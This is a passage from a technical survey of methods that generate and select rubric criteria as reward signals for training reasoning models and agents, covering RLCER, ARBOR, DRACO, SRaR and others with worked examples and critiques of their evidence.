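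Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, checked 51,583 items in the dataset and judged 98.0% of them valid, meaning correct, relevant to the problem and of the right type. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 items, and their labels matched Gemini's on 92%. If those items were typical, Gemini rejected only about two of them, so most of the eight or so disagreements must have been items that Gemini accepted and the researchers rejected. The 98% figure is therefore probably too high. The check also did not cover whether a rubric allows other solutions.

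Xie and colleagues argue that observed failures yield criteria for the errors a policy is likely to make. But they took the failures from GPT-5 and used the resulting rubrics to train much weaker Qwen models, crediting each verdict to a particular step. In a sample of 100 traces from training, those with wrong answers triggered 24.2% of the pitfalls in their rubrics, compared with 2.5% for those with right answers, so the pitfalls do describe real errors. However, there were only about 1.3 pitfalls per problem, which implies that at least two thirds of the wrong traces triggered none.

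If GPT-5 solves a problem every time, it has no wrong trace to compare, yet all but 439 of the problems have at least one pitfall. For easy problems, GPT-5 probably listed mistakes it predicted rather than mistakes found in its traces.

### A new rubric for every answer

A rubric written for a problem may miss what is wrong with a particular solution. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes a separate rubric for each question-answer pair. The answers contain written reasoning, but the criteria apply to each answer as a whole.

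The rubric generator receives a question and one answer, and writes criteria, each with a description of what scores from 0 to 5 would mean in this case. The criteria fall into three families, which the researchers fixed in advance: subjective quality (such as clarity), objective correctness, and "self-derived constraints" (such as whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps). The generator is a small model trained on about 43,000 examples written by GPT-5. A second model scores the answer on each criterion and suggests a specific correction, such as adding a step that applies the condition that a quantity cannot be negative.

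Human raters compared these rubrics with a fixed list of nine dimensions on 240 answers. They rated the generated rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, against 3.33 and 4.03 for the fixed list. The modest difference in coverage suggests that the fixed list already included most kinds of fault, and that the generated rubrics helped mainly by fitting the criteria to the answer.

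A generator that overlooks an error will not write a criterion for it, so this method is weakest where a grader most needs help. Du and colleagues warn that their models may inherit blind spots from the rubrics they learned from. Scores are also hard to compare when each rollout has its own rubric, because a higher score may only mean that the rubric was more lenient. This does little harm in *CriticGen*, which uses the criteria to revise answers, but it would undermine an advantage calculation, which has to compare rollouts by the same standard.

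### Criteria for one problem and criteria for many

Jia and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all derive criteria for one problem at a time. A criterion like "reduces 16/64 to 1/4" applies to a single problem, while "justifies every simplification by a valid rule" applies to thousands. Problem-specific criteria can state exact intermediate results, which makes them easy to check. A judge that could not solve the problem can still check whether a trace contains the number 1/4. Such criteria can also show where a particular problem is tricky, such as the 2 that is easily lost in the product of the two equations.

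But each of these criteria applies to only one problem and is based on a few traces. SRaR's dataset contains about 125,000 items, far too many for anyone to learn what good reasoning looks like by reading them all.

A criterion that holds across problems can reveal habits that recur in different subjects, and researchers can test it on thousands of traces. But it is harder to apply because the judge has to work out what counts as a valid rule in each case, which may take as much skill as finding the error without a criterion.

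### Patterns across a corpus

Lee and colleagues built the CoT Encyclopedia to find general patterns in reasoning. They started with traces from three reasoning models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. GPT-4o read the traces and proposed 4,057 criteria, each with a pair of opposite patterns, such as top-down and bottom-up reasoning. Many of the criteria were near-duplicates, so the researchers then grouped them.

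An embedding model turned each criterion into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups. The researchers did not fix the number of clusters themselves but chose it with the **silhouette score**. For one criterion, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

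$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the criterion clearly belongs in its cluster, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between clusters. Averaging the scores over all criteria gives one score for each possible number of clusters, and this procedure produced six clusters. The criterion nearest the middle of each cluster became its representative: analytical perspective, scope of approach, reasoning type, idea development, verification focus and clarification approach. GPT-4o then wrote a fuller description of each pair of patterns and assigned every trace to one pattern in each pair.

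A silhouette score measures how neatly the descriptions separate, which doesn't necessarily show whether the distinctions matter for sound reasoning. Each cluster stands for about 680 criteria on average, so rare but important ones disappear. For example, a criterion about striking out digits would probably end up under "verification focus", and readers couldn't tell from that name that it was there. The results also depend on the corpus. Traces from safety tests produced new criteria, such as whether a response is preventive or willing to take risks.

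Lee and colleagues calculated how often each pattern in a pair appeared with a correct answer, since neither is inherently better, and used this to find the best set of patterns for each benchmark. They also trained classifiers to predict the best patterns for an individual question from its text, which is possible because models tend to reason similarly about similar questions. They then told the models which patterns to follow. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1% with the best patterns for the benchmark, and to 81.0% with those predicted for each question.

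The first of these gains is hard to interpret. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, and their earlier right answers still counted, so the instructions could not lower the score. The models corrected a little under a quarter of their wrong answers to reach 79.1%, and they might have corrected some of those on a second attempt without the instructions. The further rise to 81.0% is small, but it is better evidence that the patterns matter, because both sets of instructions came with the same second chance. Outside an experiment, nobody would know which questions to retry.

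The same six criteria were more useful for comparing models. Lee and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 100,000 questions and measured how their reasoning patterns differed. Switching between mathematics and general knowledge changed the patterns by less than 0.2 standard deviations, while presenting the mathematics problems as multiple-choice instead of open questions changed them by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Models trained on multiple-choice questions considered several approaches early on, while those trained on open questions followed one approach and kept checking it. The models trained on open questions wrote "wait" 8.8 times per answer, compared with 1.9 times for the others. This kind of difference would have been hard to find with criteria written for individual problems.

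Another approach is to cluster the reasoning itself, without first asking a model to propose criteria. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) did this with 1,000 solutions to grade-school problems by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date. It used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar sentences without needing the number of groups in advance. A second model named each group, and the group's correctness rate was the share of its sentences that came from solutions with the right answer. "Calculating total cost of items" scored 100%, while "calculating combinations with restrictions" scored 0%.

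These groups are mostly topics rather than criteria. Knowing that a model fails at restricted combinations does not help a judge decide what to look for in a solution. The correctness rates are also unreliable because each sentence is scored by the outcome of its whole solution, so a good sentence counts as a failure if a later one goes wrong.

The group with a rate of 0% contains only 11 sentences, and Parupudi describes it as being about combinations of toppings, so they may all come from one or two problems. The model got 15.1% of the problems wrong. The chance that all the solutions containing these sentences failed would be about one in a billion if the sentences came from 11 unrelated solutions, but 15% if they all came from one. The paper's significance test treats the sentences as independent, so it provides little evidence about whether this weakness is systematic.

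### A stored tree of criteria

Not every general criterion suits every step. For example, a criterion that checks whether a formula fits the situation is relevant when a step applies a formula, but not when it restates the question. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents DG-PRM, a method that keeps a large collection of criteria and selects a few for each step.

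To build the collection, a judge compares better and worse outputs and explains why one is better. In an example from the paper, a judge notes that a trace about a satellite used the formula for escape velocity instead of the one for orbital velocity. This might lead to the criterion that a trace uses the right formula for the physical situation. An automated validator discards poor criteria. An algorithm then merges remaining criteria that have very similar embeddings and arranges the resulting set in a "reward tree", with broad criteria as parents and specific ones as children. New criteria can be added to the tree later.

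For each new step, a model reads the step and up to 20 earlier steps with their scores, then selects the relevant parent criteria. If it judges that any of these need a closer look, it describes the aspects to examine, and the method selects the child criteria whose embeddings are close to those descriptions. Each step gets 3.7 criteria on average. Chemistry questions needed more child criteria than general science questions did.

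The method does not add the scores together. It generates several candidates for the next step and looks for **Pareto dominance**: one candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the candidates for the second step of the sweets problem receive these scores out of 5:

| Candidate | Validity | Clarity | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
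| A: divides top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B: strikes out the sixes to get 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C: divides top and bottom by 2 to get 8/32, and explains why this is allowed | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other. Training uses only pairs in which one candidate dominates, here A over B, and makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one. The method therefore does not require weighting clarity against progress.

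The drawback is that a higher score on one minor criterion can keep a bad step from being dominated. B is invalid and C is sound, but B scores higher on progress, so C does not dominate it and the comparison is discarded. This becomes more likely as the number of criteria grows. If scores on different criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two candidates would dominate the other in a quarter of cases with three criteria, and in one case in 128 with eight. Real scores are related, and in four sets of science and commonsense questions, 62–81% of the candidates were still usable. Selection by dominance raised the accuracy of final answers by 1.8 to 4.0 points compared with pairing the highest-scoring candidate with random others.

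PRMBench, which tests whether a model can detect various kinds of error in mathematical reasoning, provides more direct evidence about steps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5 as a critic without DG-PRM and 76.5 with it. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.6 to 65.2. Extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement. In a separate comparison, DG-PRM scored 72.3, while a critic that took a majority vote over 50 samples scored 67.5 and used about twice as many tokens.

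To test whether the criteria carry over to other subjects, Yin and colleagues also used a tree built from general science questions to train a model for chemistry. DG-PRM still worked well. A conventional outcome reward model and a critic that gave verdicts without reasoning first both lost much of their benefit, and in some cases left the chemistry model worse than before training.

A stored criterion can also spread a mistake, because the method may apply it to many later problems. In the satellite example, the question is what happens to the orbit when the satellite's speed decreases, and the judge labels it a misconception that the satellite would move inward. But a satellite that brakes does fall inward, even though a slower circular orbit is wider. A criterion based on the judge's comment would penalise sound reasoning about braking. Yin and colleagues accept that the validator may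 miss some criteria that conflict with human expectations, and they recommend human supervision of the tree.

*ARBOR* (2026), a later method for agents that search for information, also stores criteria that apply across questions, but selects them by past performance rather than relevance to a step. It uses only two at a time, the criterion with the highest cumulative correlation and another that rotates among the next strongest. A judge compares the rollouts in a group on both criteria, so the policy can learn even when every rollout has the same outcome. Training uses only the ordinary reward until the store contains its first criterion.

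## Criteria that change as the model trains

A sound criterion becomes useless for training once it is saturated, meaning that every rollout satisfies it, because it then no longer affects the advantages. A criterion that every rollout fails has no effect either. Several methods from 2026 therefore revise or replace criteria while the policy trains. Finding new criteria that distinguish between rollouts is easy, but making sure that they favour the better reasoning is harder.

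### How criteria saturate

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in agents that carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps. An agent trained with a fixed list of 21 criteria reached a pass rate of around 95% within about 25 of the 100 training steps. When a model rewrote the criteria for each group of rollouts, the pass rate averaged 67% or 74%, depending on the version of the method. The method asks for criteria that some rollout will probably fail and drops any that every rollout passes, so the lower pass rates don't show that the new criteria were better.

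Saturated criteria also give the remaining ones too much influence. Suppose a rubric has five criteria with equal weights, and four rollouts with the same outcome all satisfy the first four. The judge decides that only one rollout satisfies the fifth. The rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1.73 for that rollout and −0.58 for the others. The advantages would be the same if only that rollout had found the right answer. If the fifth verdict was a mistake, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct answer.

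In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that responses can tie, or receive the same reward, for two reasons. The responses may be nearly identical, or the rubric may miss a real difference between them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering questions and writing rubrics for whole answers. All responses tied in 27–32% of groups at the checkpoints up to step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000. Their own method, RACE, measures how varied the responses are and retrains the rubric writer only on groups where varied responses tied. Retraining starts when high-scoring ties become common and stops when the rubric writer no longer improves.

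RACE rewards a new rubric for separating two stored responses in the order the old rubric ranked them. But the old rubric hardly distinguished the responses in the groups these pairs come from, so their order may be little more than noise. A new rubric can receive this reward by exaggerating an arbitrary difference. Avoiding that requires independent evidence about which response is better.

### One model that solves problems and writes criteria

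Sheng and colleagues take that evidence from the answer key. Their method, RLCER, uses a single model in two roles, which they call the reasoner and the rubricator. Here they are the solver and the writer. Training on one problem works as follows:

1. The solver produces eight rollouts, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. The writer reads the problem and one of the traces, and produces a rubric of 5 to 15 criteria. Merits carry 1 to 5 points, and flaws carry −1 to −5. The writer repeats this for each trace.
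3. A judge that stays fixed throughout training decides whether each trace satisfies each criterion.
4. A program checks the eight answers and keeps only the **valid** criteria.
5. The solver and the writer receive separate rewards, and both rewards update the same model.

Let **v**_k be the list of eight verdicts on criterion k, and let **z** record which of the eight answers are correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The criterion is valid if

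$$\text{corr}(\mathbf{v}_k, \mathbf{z}) > 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{std}(\mathbf{v}_k) > 0$$

The second condition removes saturated criteria. If s_k is the number of points for criterion k and v_k is the verdict on a particular trace, the solver's reward for that trace is

$$r_{\text{solver}} = r_{\text{outcome}} + \text{norm}\Bigl(\sum_{k\ \text{valid}} s_k v_k\Bigr)$$

The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The function norm rescales the points so that the lowest possible total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The combined reward is therefore between 1 and 2 for a right answer and between −1 and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer always scores below a right one, regardless of its rubric points.

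The writer's reward for a rubric of K criteria is

$$r_{\text{writer}} = \frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where the format reward is 1 if a program can read the rubric and 0 otherwise. A readable rubric with 4 valid criteria out of 10 earns 1.4. As the solver improves, old criteria saturate and stop counting as valid, so the writer has to find new ones to keep its reward.

The model writes the individual criteria, but people and a stronger model shaped them. The prompt for writing them sets out five categories: planning, checking and correcting errors, clarity, efficiency, and aspects specific to the question. Before the reinforcement learning, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 40,000 examples from Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a stronger model from ByteDance. Half of these examples showed how to write rubrics. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned from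 Doubao's verdicts.

In early attempts, Doubao wrote rubrics that listed only things that the given trace already did. The prompt now requires Doubao to write a rubric on which that trace scores below the midpoint, so it has to look for improvements even when the trace is excellent.

### The validity test on eight rollouts

Suppose four of the eight rollouts are correct. If a correct rollouts and b wrong ones satisfy a criterion, the correlation is

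$$\text{corr} = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{(a+b)(8-a-b)}}$$

A few cases show how strict the test is:

| Correct rollouts that satisfy it | Wrong rollouts that satisfy it | Correlation | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | No |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.58 | No |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Undefined | No |

With this even split, a criterion passes if more correct rollouts than wrong ones satisfy it. The threshold of 0.2 adds no further requirement, and a criterion irrelevant to the reasoning can easily pass by luck.

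The test can also reject a good criterion. In the sweets problem, suppose two of the four correct rollouts cancel the sixes in 16/64, while the four wrong ones simplify the fraction properly but then take a quarter of the wrong number. The criterion "justifies every simplification by a valid rule" then gives the fourth row of the table. Because the invalid step appears only in correct rollouts here, RLCER would discard the criterion for this problem and would not penalize cancelling digits.

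When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, **z** does not vary, so no correlation exists and no criterion is valid. The rubric therefore cannot distinguish between the traces in these groups, and neither can an outcome reward.

Criteria that describe flaws raise a further problem, because the judge returns "true" when a trace contains the flaw. Genuine flaws should be more common in wrong rollouts, so they would correlate negatively with right answers and the published rule would reject them. A flaw would pass only if it were more common in correct rollouts, and those rollouts would then lose points for it. The code may reverse the verdicts on flaws before applying the rule, but the formulas don't include this step.

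The paper's own example includes criteria of this kind. The problem asks how many years after 2013 and before 10000 have four digits that are consecutive numbers in any order, as 2013 does. The answer is 149, but the model found 131. One generated criterion deducts two points for listing small sets of digits by hand instead of using a permutation formula, and Sheng and colleagues say this identifies the cause of the miscalculation. But the model listed the years beginning with 2 correctly. It fell short by 18 because it left out the years with the same sets of digits that begin with 3 or 4. A trace that listed every case by hand would have reached the right answer and still lost the points. Listing by hand may make mistakes more likely, but a reader who relied on this criterion would look for the error in the wrong place.

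### Results of RLCER

Sheng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems and compared RLCER with training on the outcome reward alone. The three SuperGPQA sets each contain 100 questions from specialist subjects. Each figure is the average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Benchmark | 4B, outcome only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, outcome only | 8B, RLCER |
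|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

The average gain is 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one, though each model did worse on one benchmark. Some of the gains are tiny. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the larger model's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to 4 more right answers in 480 attempts. The table does not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Most of the differences are gains, including on subjects outside mathematics, and this pattern is better evidence than any single row.

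Sheng and colleagues trained models with both methods for 1,500 steps, but RLCER also requires generating a rubric for every trace, which they acknowledge takes more time. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether using the extra computation for more outcome training would have helped as much.

Another run on the larger model rewarded the writer only for correct formatting. The model's average score on the three mathematics competitions was higher than with outcome training alone but lower than with the full method. In the full method, the average correlation between verdicts and right answers rose during training, while the solver's rubric score fell. Without the validity reward, the correlation stayed flat and the rubric score rose, which is consistent with the criteria becoming easier to satisfy.

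This shows that the writer learned to produce more valid criteria, which is what it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence that the criteria described reasoning better. A criterion that amounted to "reaches the right total" would have an excellent correlation but would add almost nothing to the outcome reward.

Sheng and colleagues also put generated criteria into the prompt as hints for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy improved, and on the AIME problems the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts seems to have improved more, which they attribute to wider exploration. But the writer bases its criteria on an attempt at the same problem, so a hint may reveal part of that attempt. Comparing these hints with general advice, such as "check your work", would help to separate the two explanations.

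### Right answers in the "outcome-free" experiment

On the *RLCER* project page, Sheng, Ma and colleagues say that the method's criteria provide "meaningful learning signals even without outcome rewards". The solver's accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 rose even when its rubric score was its only reward. In a control run that replaced the rubric scores with random numbers, accuracy did not improve and fell suddenly after about 200 steps.

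Right answers still affected the reward, because the validity test uses them to choose the criteria. A merit is valid only if correct rollouts satisfy it more often than wrong ones do, so a sum of valid merits must give correct rollouts a higher average score, regardless of their content.

This would happen even if the verdicts were meaningless. If the judge decided every verdict by coin toss in a group with four correct and four wrong rollouts, correct rollouts would satisfy an average of 69% of the criteria that passed the validity test and wrong ones 31%, so the test would make random verdicts reward correct answers.

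The random numbers in the control run never went through this test, so they carried no information about the answers. A more informative control would put random verdicts through the same test and train on the criteria that passed. If the solver learned nearly as much from these criteria, their wording would matter little. The experiment shows that correct answers can guide training indirectly, through the choice of criteria, but not that the model could learn without correct answers. RLCER cannot run on problems without known answers.

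### What other methods keep and discard

*EvoRubric* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that stay fixed, rubrics that an outside model revises, and rubrics that the policy learns to write. The type of rubric affects cost. Methods also differ in what they keep from one update to the next and whether correct answers influence that selection.

Methods whose criteria change during training cover a range of tasks. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ARBOR* train agents that search for information, while DRACO trains agents that use apps. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AudioRubrics, which trains a model to reason about sound recordings.

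| Method | When criteria change | What carries over | How right answers affect the criteria | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCER | For every trace | The writer's training | Correlation must exceed 0.2 | 1.3 points over outcome reward (8B average) |
| ARBOR | After every eight accepted drafts | Up to six criteria | Correlation must not be negative | 2.0–4.2 points over outcome reward |
| ARCO | For every action | The rubric model's training | Step scores must add up to the outcome | 1.4–2.8 points over the better of two outcome-only methods |
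| DRACO | For every group of rollouts | Nothing | Not at all | 5.3 points over outcome reward |
| AudioRubrics | Whenever a question comes up again | Criteria for that question | Only through the initial rubric | 5.3 points over the untrained model (MMSU) |

The last column does not rank the methods, because the tasks, models and baselines differ.

### A store that outlasts one problem

ARBOR tests its criteria for longer than RLCER does. An external model, Qwen3-Plus, compares the best rollout in a group with the worst and with the second best, then drafts criteria about how the agents searched. ARBOR keeps a draft if its scores vary enough across the group and do not tend to fall as answer quality rises, measuring quality by word overlap with the reference answer. Once eight drafts have accumulated, Qwen3-Plus turns them into general criteria. In one case, it merged three drafts into a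 single criterion because all three were about identifying exactly who or what a question refers to before looking up details.

ARBOR removes a stored criterion if its scores barely vary in more than five consecutive uses, or if its correlation over all uses falls below zero. The most used criterion scored 101 groups, or about 800 rollouts, while a criterion in RLCER scores eight rollouts. Chance therefore affects its correlation much less, although ARBOR's threshold of zero is more lenient than RLCER's.

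Stored criteria also work on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, where RLCER has no valid criteria. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of groups whose answers all received the same reward fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. The largest relative drop was among groups with only wrong answers, from 14.3% to 5.6%.

However, a difference in scores is not necessarily useful. ARBOR gives the criteria a small weight of 0.1, but if the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO ordinarily does, this weight cancels out when the outcomes are equal and no longer limits the criteria's influence.

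Accuracy on four sets of questions suggests that the criteria helped overall. ARBOR beat outcome training by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. It also beat DAPO, which discards groups with identical outcomes, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. Qwen3-Plus both supplied the training scores and graded these answers, but the gains were nearly the same when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played no part in training, graded them. The gains over outcome training were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points, when answers had to match the reference exactly.

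ARBOR's accuracy was 1.0 to 2.7 points lower when it discarded each draft after a single group than when it used the store. Rubrics written in advance for each question led to even lower accuracy. This is some of the clearest evidence that a criterion's past record is worth keeping.

Removing saturated criteria might let the policy return to old mistakes that are no longer penalised. *EvoRubric* keeps its starting criteria permanently and adds new ones. DRACO's results suggest that forgetting was not a serious problem for its agent, which satisfied 91.3% of the fixed criteria without ever training on them, compared with about 95% for agents that did.

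### Criteria that only need to vary

DRACO is for tasks where no program can check success. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria from the task description and adds more after reading each of six rollouts. It merges the proposals, removes duplicates and judges each rollout, with "not applicable" as a third possible verdict. If a rollout passes p criteria and fails f, its reward is

$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

Nine passes and three failures give 0.5. The method then spreads the resulting advantage over the steps that the judge cites. The process starts again the next time the same task comes up.

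DRACO drops a criterion if no rollout failed it, but keeps one that every rollout failed. It does not test whether a criterion is related to success. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to check whether the criteria describe the task faithfully, and that a consistent judge can still be systematically wrong.

The judge's knowledge mattered. The full method raised success on ordinary AppWorld tasks from 69.4% to 85.3%, while training on the environment's own tests reached 80.0%. When the agent judged its own rollouts, success was 81.1%, about the same as with a fixed rubric and GPT-5.4 as judge. Training on random rewards reached 74.0%, so not all of the gain over the untrained agent can be credited to the criteria.

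AudioRubrics also selects criteria for variation. Gemini-3.1-Pro listens to a recording, reads the question and its correct answer, and writes an initial rubric. At each training step, it reads eight rollouts and proposes more criteria, including flaws it has noticed. Unlike RLCER's published formulas, AudioRubrics explicitly reverses the verdicts on flaws, so that 1 always means a good result.

The method then removes any criterion whose verdicts are identical for all eight rollouts. It ranks the others by standard deviation, keeps those with the highest, and has Gemini set new weights. It reuses the remaining criteria the next time the same question comes up.

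For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is highest when half the rollouts satisfy the criterion. A criterion that four of the eight rollouts satisfy therefore ranks first, whether those four are the best or the worst, while one that only a single excellent rollout satisfies ranks last. The method also discards criteria that no rollout yet satisfies, even though they might become useful slightly later in training. A separate reward for right answers limits the damage from a badly chosen criterion, but it can't correct that damage when all the answers are right.

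AudioRubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding, from 60.6% to 65.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from perception questions, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.8%. On reasoning questions, it rose only from 79.8% to 80.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement in perception to criteria that tie the reasoning to the recording. Some of the improvement may also come from Gemini's better perception of audio, which could have influenced the model through the criteria and verdicts. Gemini scored 81.1% on the perception questions.

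### Scores that change more than the words

ARCO trains a separate rubric model alongside the policy. For each action, the rubric model writes three criteria and gives each a score between −1 and 1. The average of the three is the step score s_t. If R is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, training the rubric model reduces

$$\Bigl(\sum_t s_t - R\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

where KL is a penalty for moving away from the wording that the model used at the start. Tian and colleagues took that wording from criteria by GPT-5.4. Both models learn from the same rollouts, and the policy trains on outcomes alone for the first few epochs so that the rubric model has time to adjust.

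The first term constrains only the sum of the step scores. If an agent searches twice and then answers correctly, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy it, and so do 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5. The outcome of one rollout is not enough to determine which search deserved the credit, although patterns across many rollouts may help.

The formula also does little to train the model to write better criteria. Tian and colleagues explain that the error in the step scores does not pass back through the choice of words. It changes the wording only indirectly, because the parts of the model that write and score share most of their parameters, and the penalty limits such changes. The criteria differ from action to action, but training mainly changes how the model scores steps.

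ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of model and question set. On 500 test questions from HotpotQA, which each require two pieces of information, replacing ARCO's generated criteria with three fixed ones lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 38.0% with a Qwen policy and from 36.4% to 35.0% with a Llama policy. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion, which suggests that writing useful criteria for these searches does not require a very capable model.

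### Specific criteria or changing criteria

These comparisons mostly test two things at once. In ARCO, the generated criteria are specific to each action, while the fixed ones have to cover a whole set of questions. The fixed criteria might do worse because they are too general, even if the policy never changed. A direct test would keep the criteria specific to each action but freeze the rubric model while the policy trains. None of ARCO's three ablations does this.

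DRACO's comparison has the same difficulty, since its fixed rubric covers every task and each changing rubric is specific to one. Even with the advantage of being task-specific, the changing rubrics achieved little without credit for individual steps. They raised success on ordinary tasks from 81.1% to 82.1%, but success on harder tasks was 59.3%, compared with 60.5% for the fixed rubric. They did better on a stricter measure, which requires an agent to complete every task in a related set. On ordinary tasks, that score rose from 59.9% to 64.9%.

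The fixed rubric had passed about 90% a quarter of the way through training, yet the agent trained on it finished within a point of the other agent on ordinary tasks. Either most of the useful learning happened before the criteria saturated, or the few remaining failures were enough to learn from. Saturation removes information from the reward, but DRACO's results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much.

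RLCER's run without the validity reward comes closer to isolating the effect of changing the criteria during training. In both runs, the writer produces new criteria for every trace; only the run with the reward trains it to make them valid. The writer trained for validity did better, but the evidence comes from training curves for one model on three mathematics competitions.

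## Assigning criterion scores to individual steps

Many criteria describe a single step, yet most methods combine the results into one score for the whole trace. Xie and colleagues measured how often such a score is wrong for an individual step. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a language model check every step. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in these solutions were wrong (350 of 1,928). A single score would reinforce these wrong steps along with the correct ones. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct (1,622 of 3,252), and a single score would discourage them.

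The second figure depends on what counts as correct. The checking model was instructed to assume that all earlier steps were right, so a step that follows properly from a mistake passes. If a solution to the sweets problem starts by wrongly giving the share of red sweets as 18/64, simplifying that to 9/32 still counts as a correct step.

Many of these errors also cancel out over a long training run, because sound steps appear more often in successful solutions. Scoring steps separately should therefore speed up learning in most cases.

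### From verdicts to step advantages

SRaR, the method that Xie and colleagues built to address this, uses the rubrics of key steps (SUGGEST), mistakes (PITFALL) and optional clever moves (BONUS) that GPT-5 derived from right and wrong solutions. Training on one problem works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, each divided into steps with numbered headings.
2. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads each solution. For every item in the rubric, it decides whether the item applies and gives the number of the step concerned.
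3. The verdicts become points. The SUGGEST items share 0.8 points equally and the BONUS items share 1.0, while the PITFALL items share a penalty of 1.0.
4. The method adds up the points for each step and compares the total with the same-numbered step in the other solutions.
5. It adds the result to the outcome advantage of every token in that step.

Let d_{k,i} be the total for step k in rollout i. The mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k cover the rollouts in which the judge tied at least one item to step k. If A_i is the ordinary outcome advantage, each token in the step receives

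$$\hat A_{k,i} = A_i + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the rubric for the sweets problem has four SUGGEST items, worth 0.2 each, and two PITFALL items, worth −0.5 each. In a group of four rollouts, every second step arrives at 1/4 and earns 0.2. The digit-cancelling one also triggers a pitfall, which leaves it with −0.3. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so the scores normalise to −1.73 and +0.58:

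| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Points for step 2 | Normalised | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cancels digits | +1.00 | −0.3 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Correct, sound | +1.00 | 0.2 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, but step 2 is sound | −1.00 | 0.2 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, but step 2 is sound | −1.00 | 0.2 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

Digit-cancelling still had a positive advantage when a rubric score applied to the whole trace, but training now makes it less likely. The first step of the same solution keeps its advantage of +1 if it earns the same points in all four rollouts.

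Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it does with scores for whole traces, so a pitfall with a 0.01-point penalty would have the same effect as one with a 0.5-point penalty.

All of this relies on the judge getting both the verdict and the step number right. Two of the researchers labelled 664 items from 100 solutions, and the judge agreed with them on 89.3% of verdicts and 80.7% of step numbers. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, about 28% of items would have at least one. Running the same judge again would not help much, because its repeated verdicts on the same solution matched 98.3% of the time.

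### Accuracy on mathematics and code

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last two methods used the same rubrics and judge, so comparing them tests the effect of where each method assigns the scores.

| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Outcome reward (DAPO) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric score per solution | 68.96 | 73.06 |
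| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

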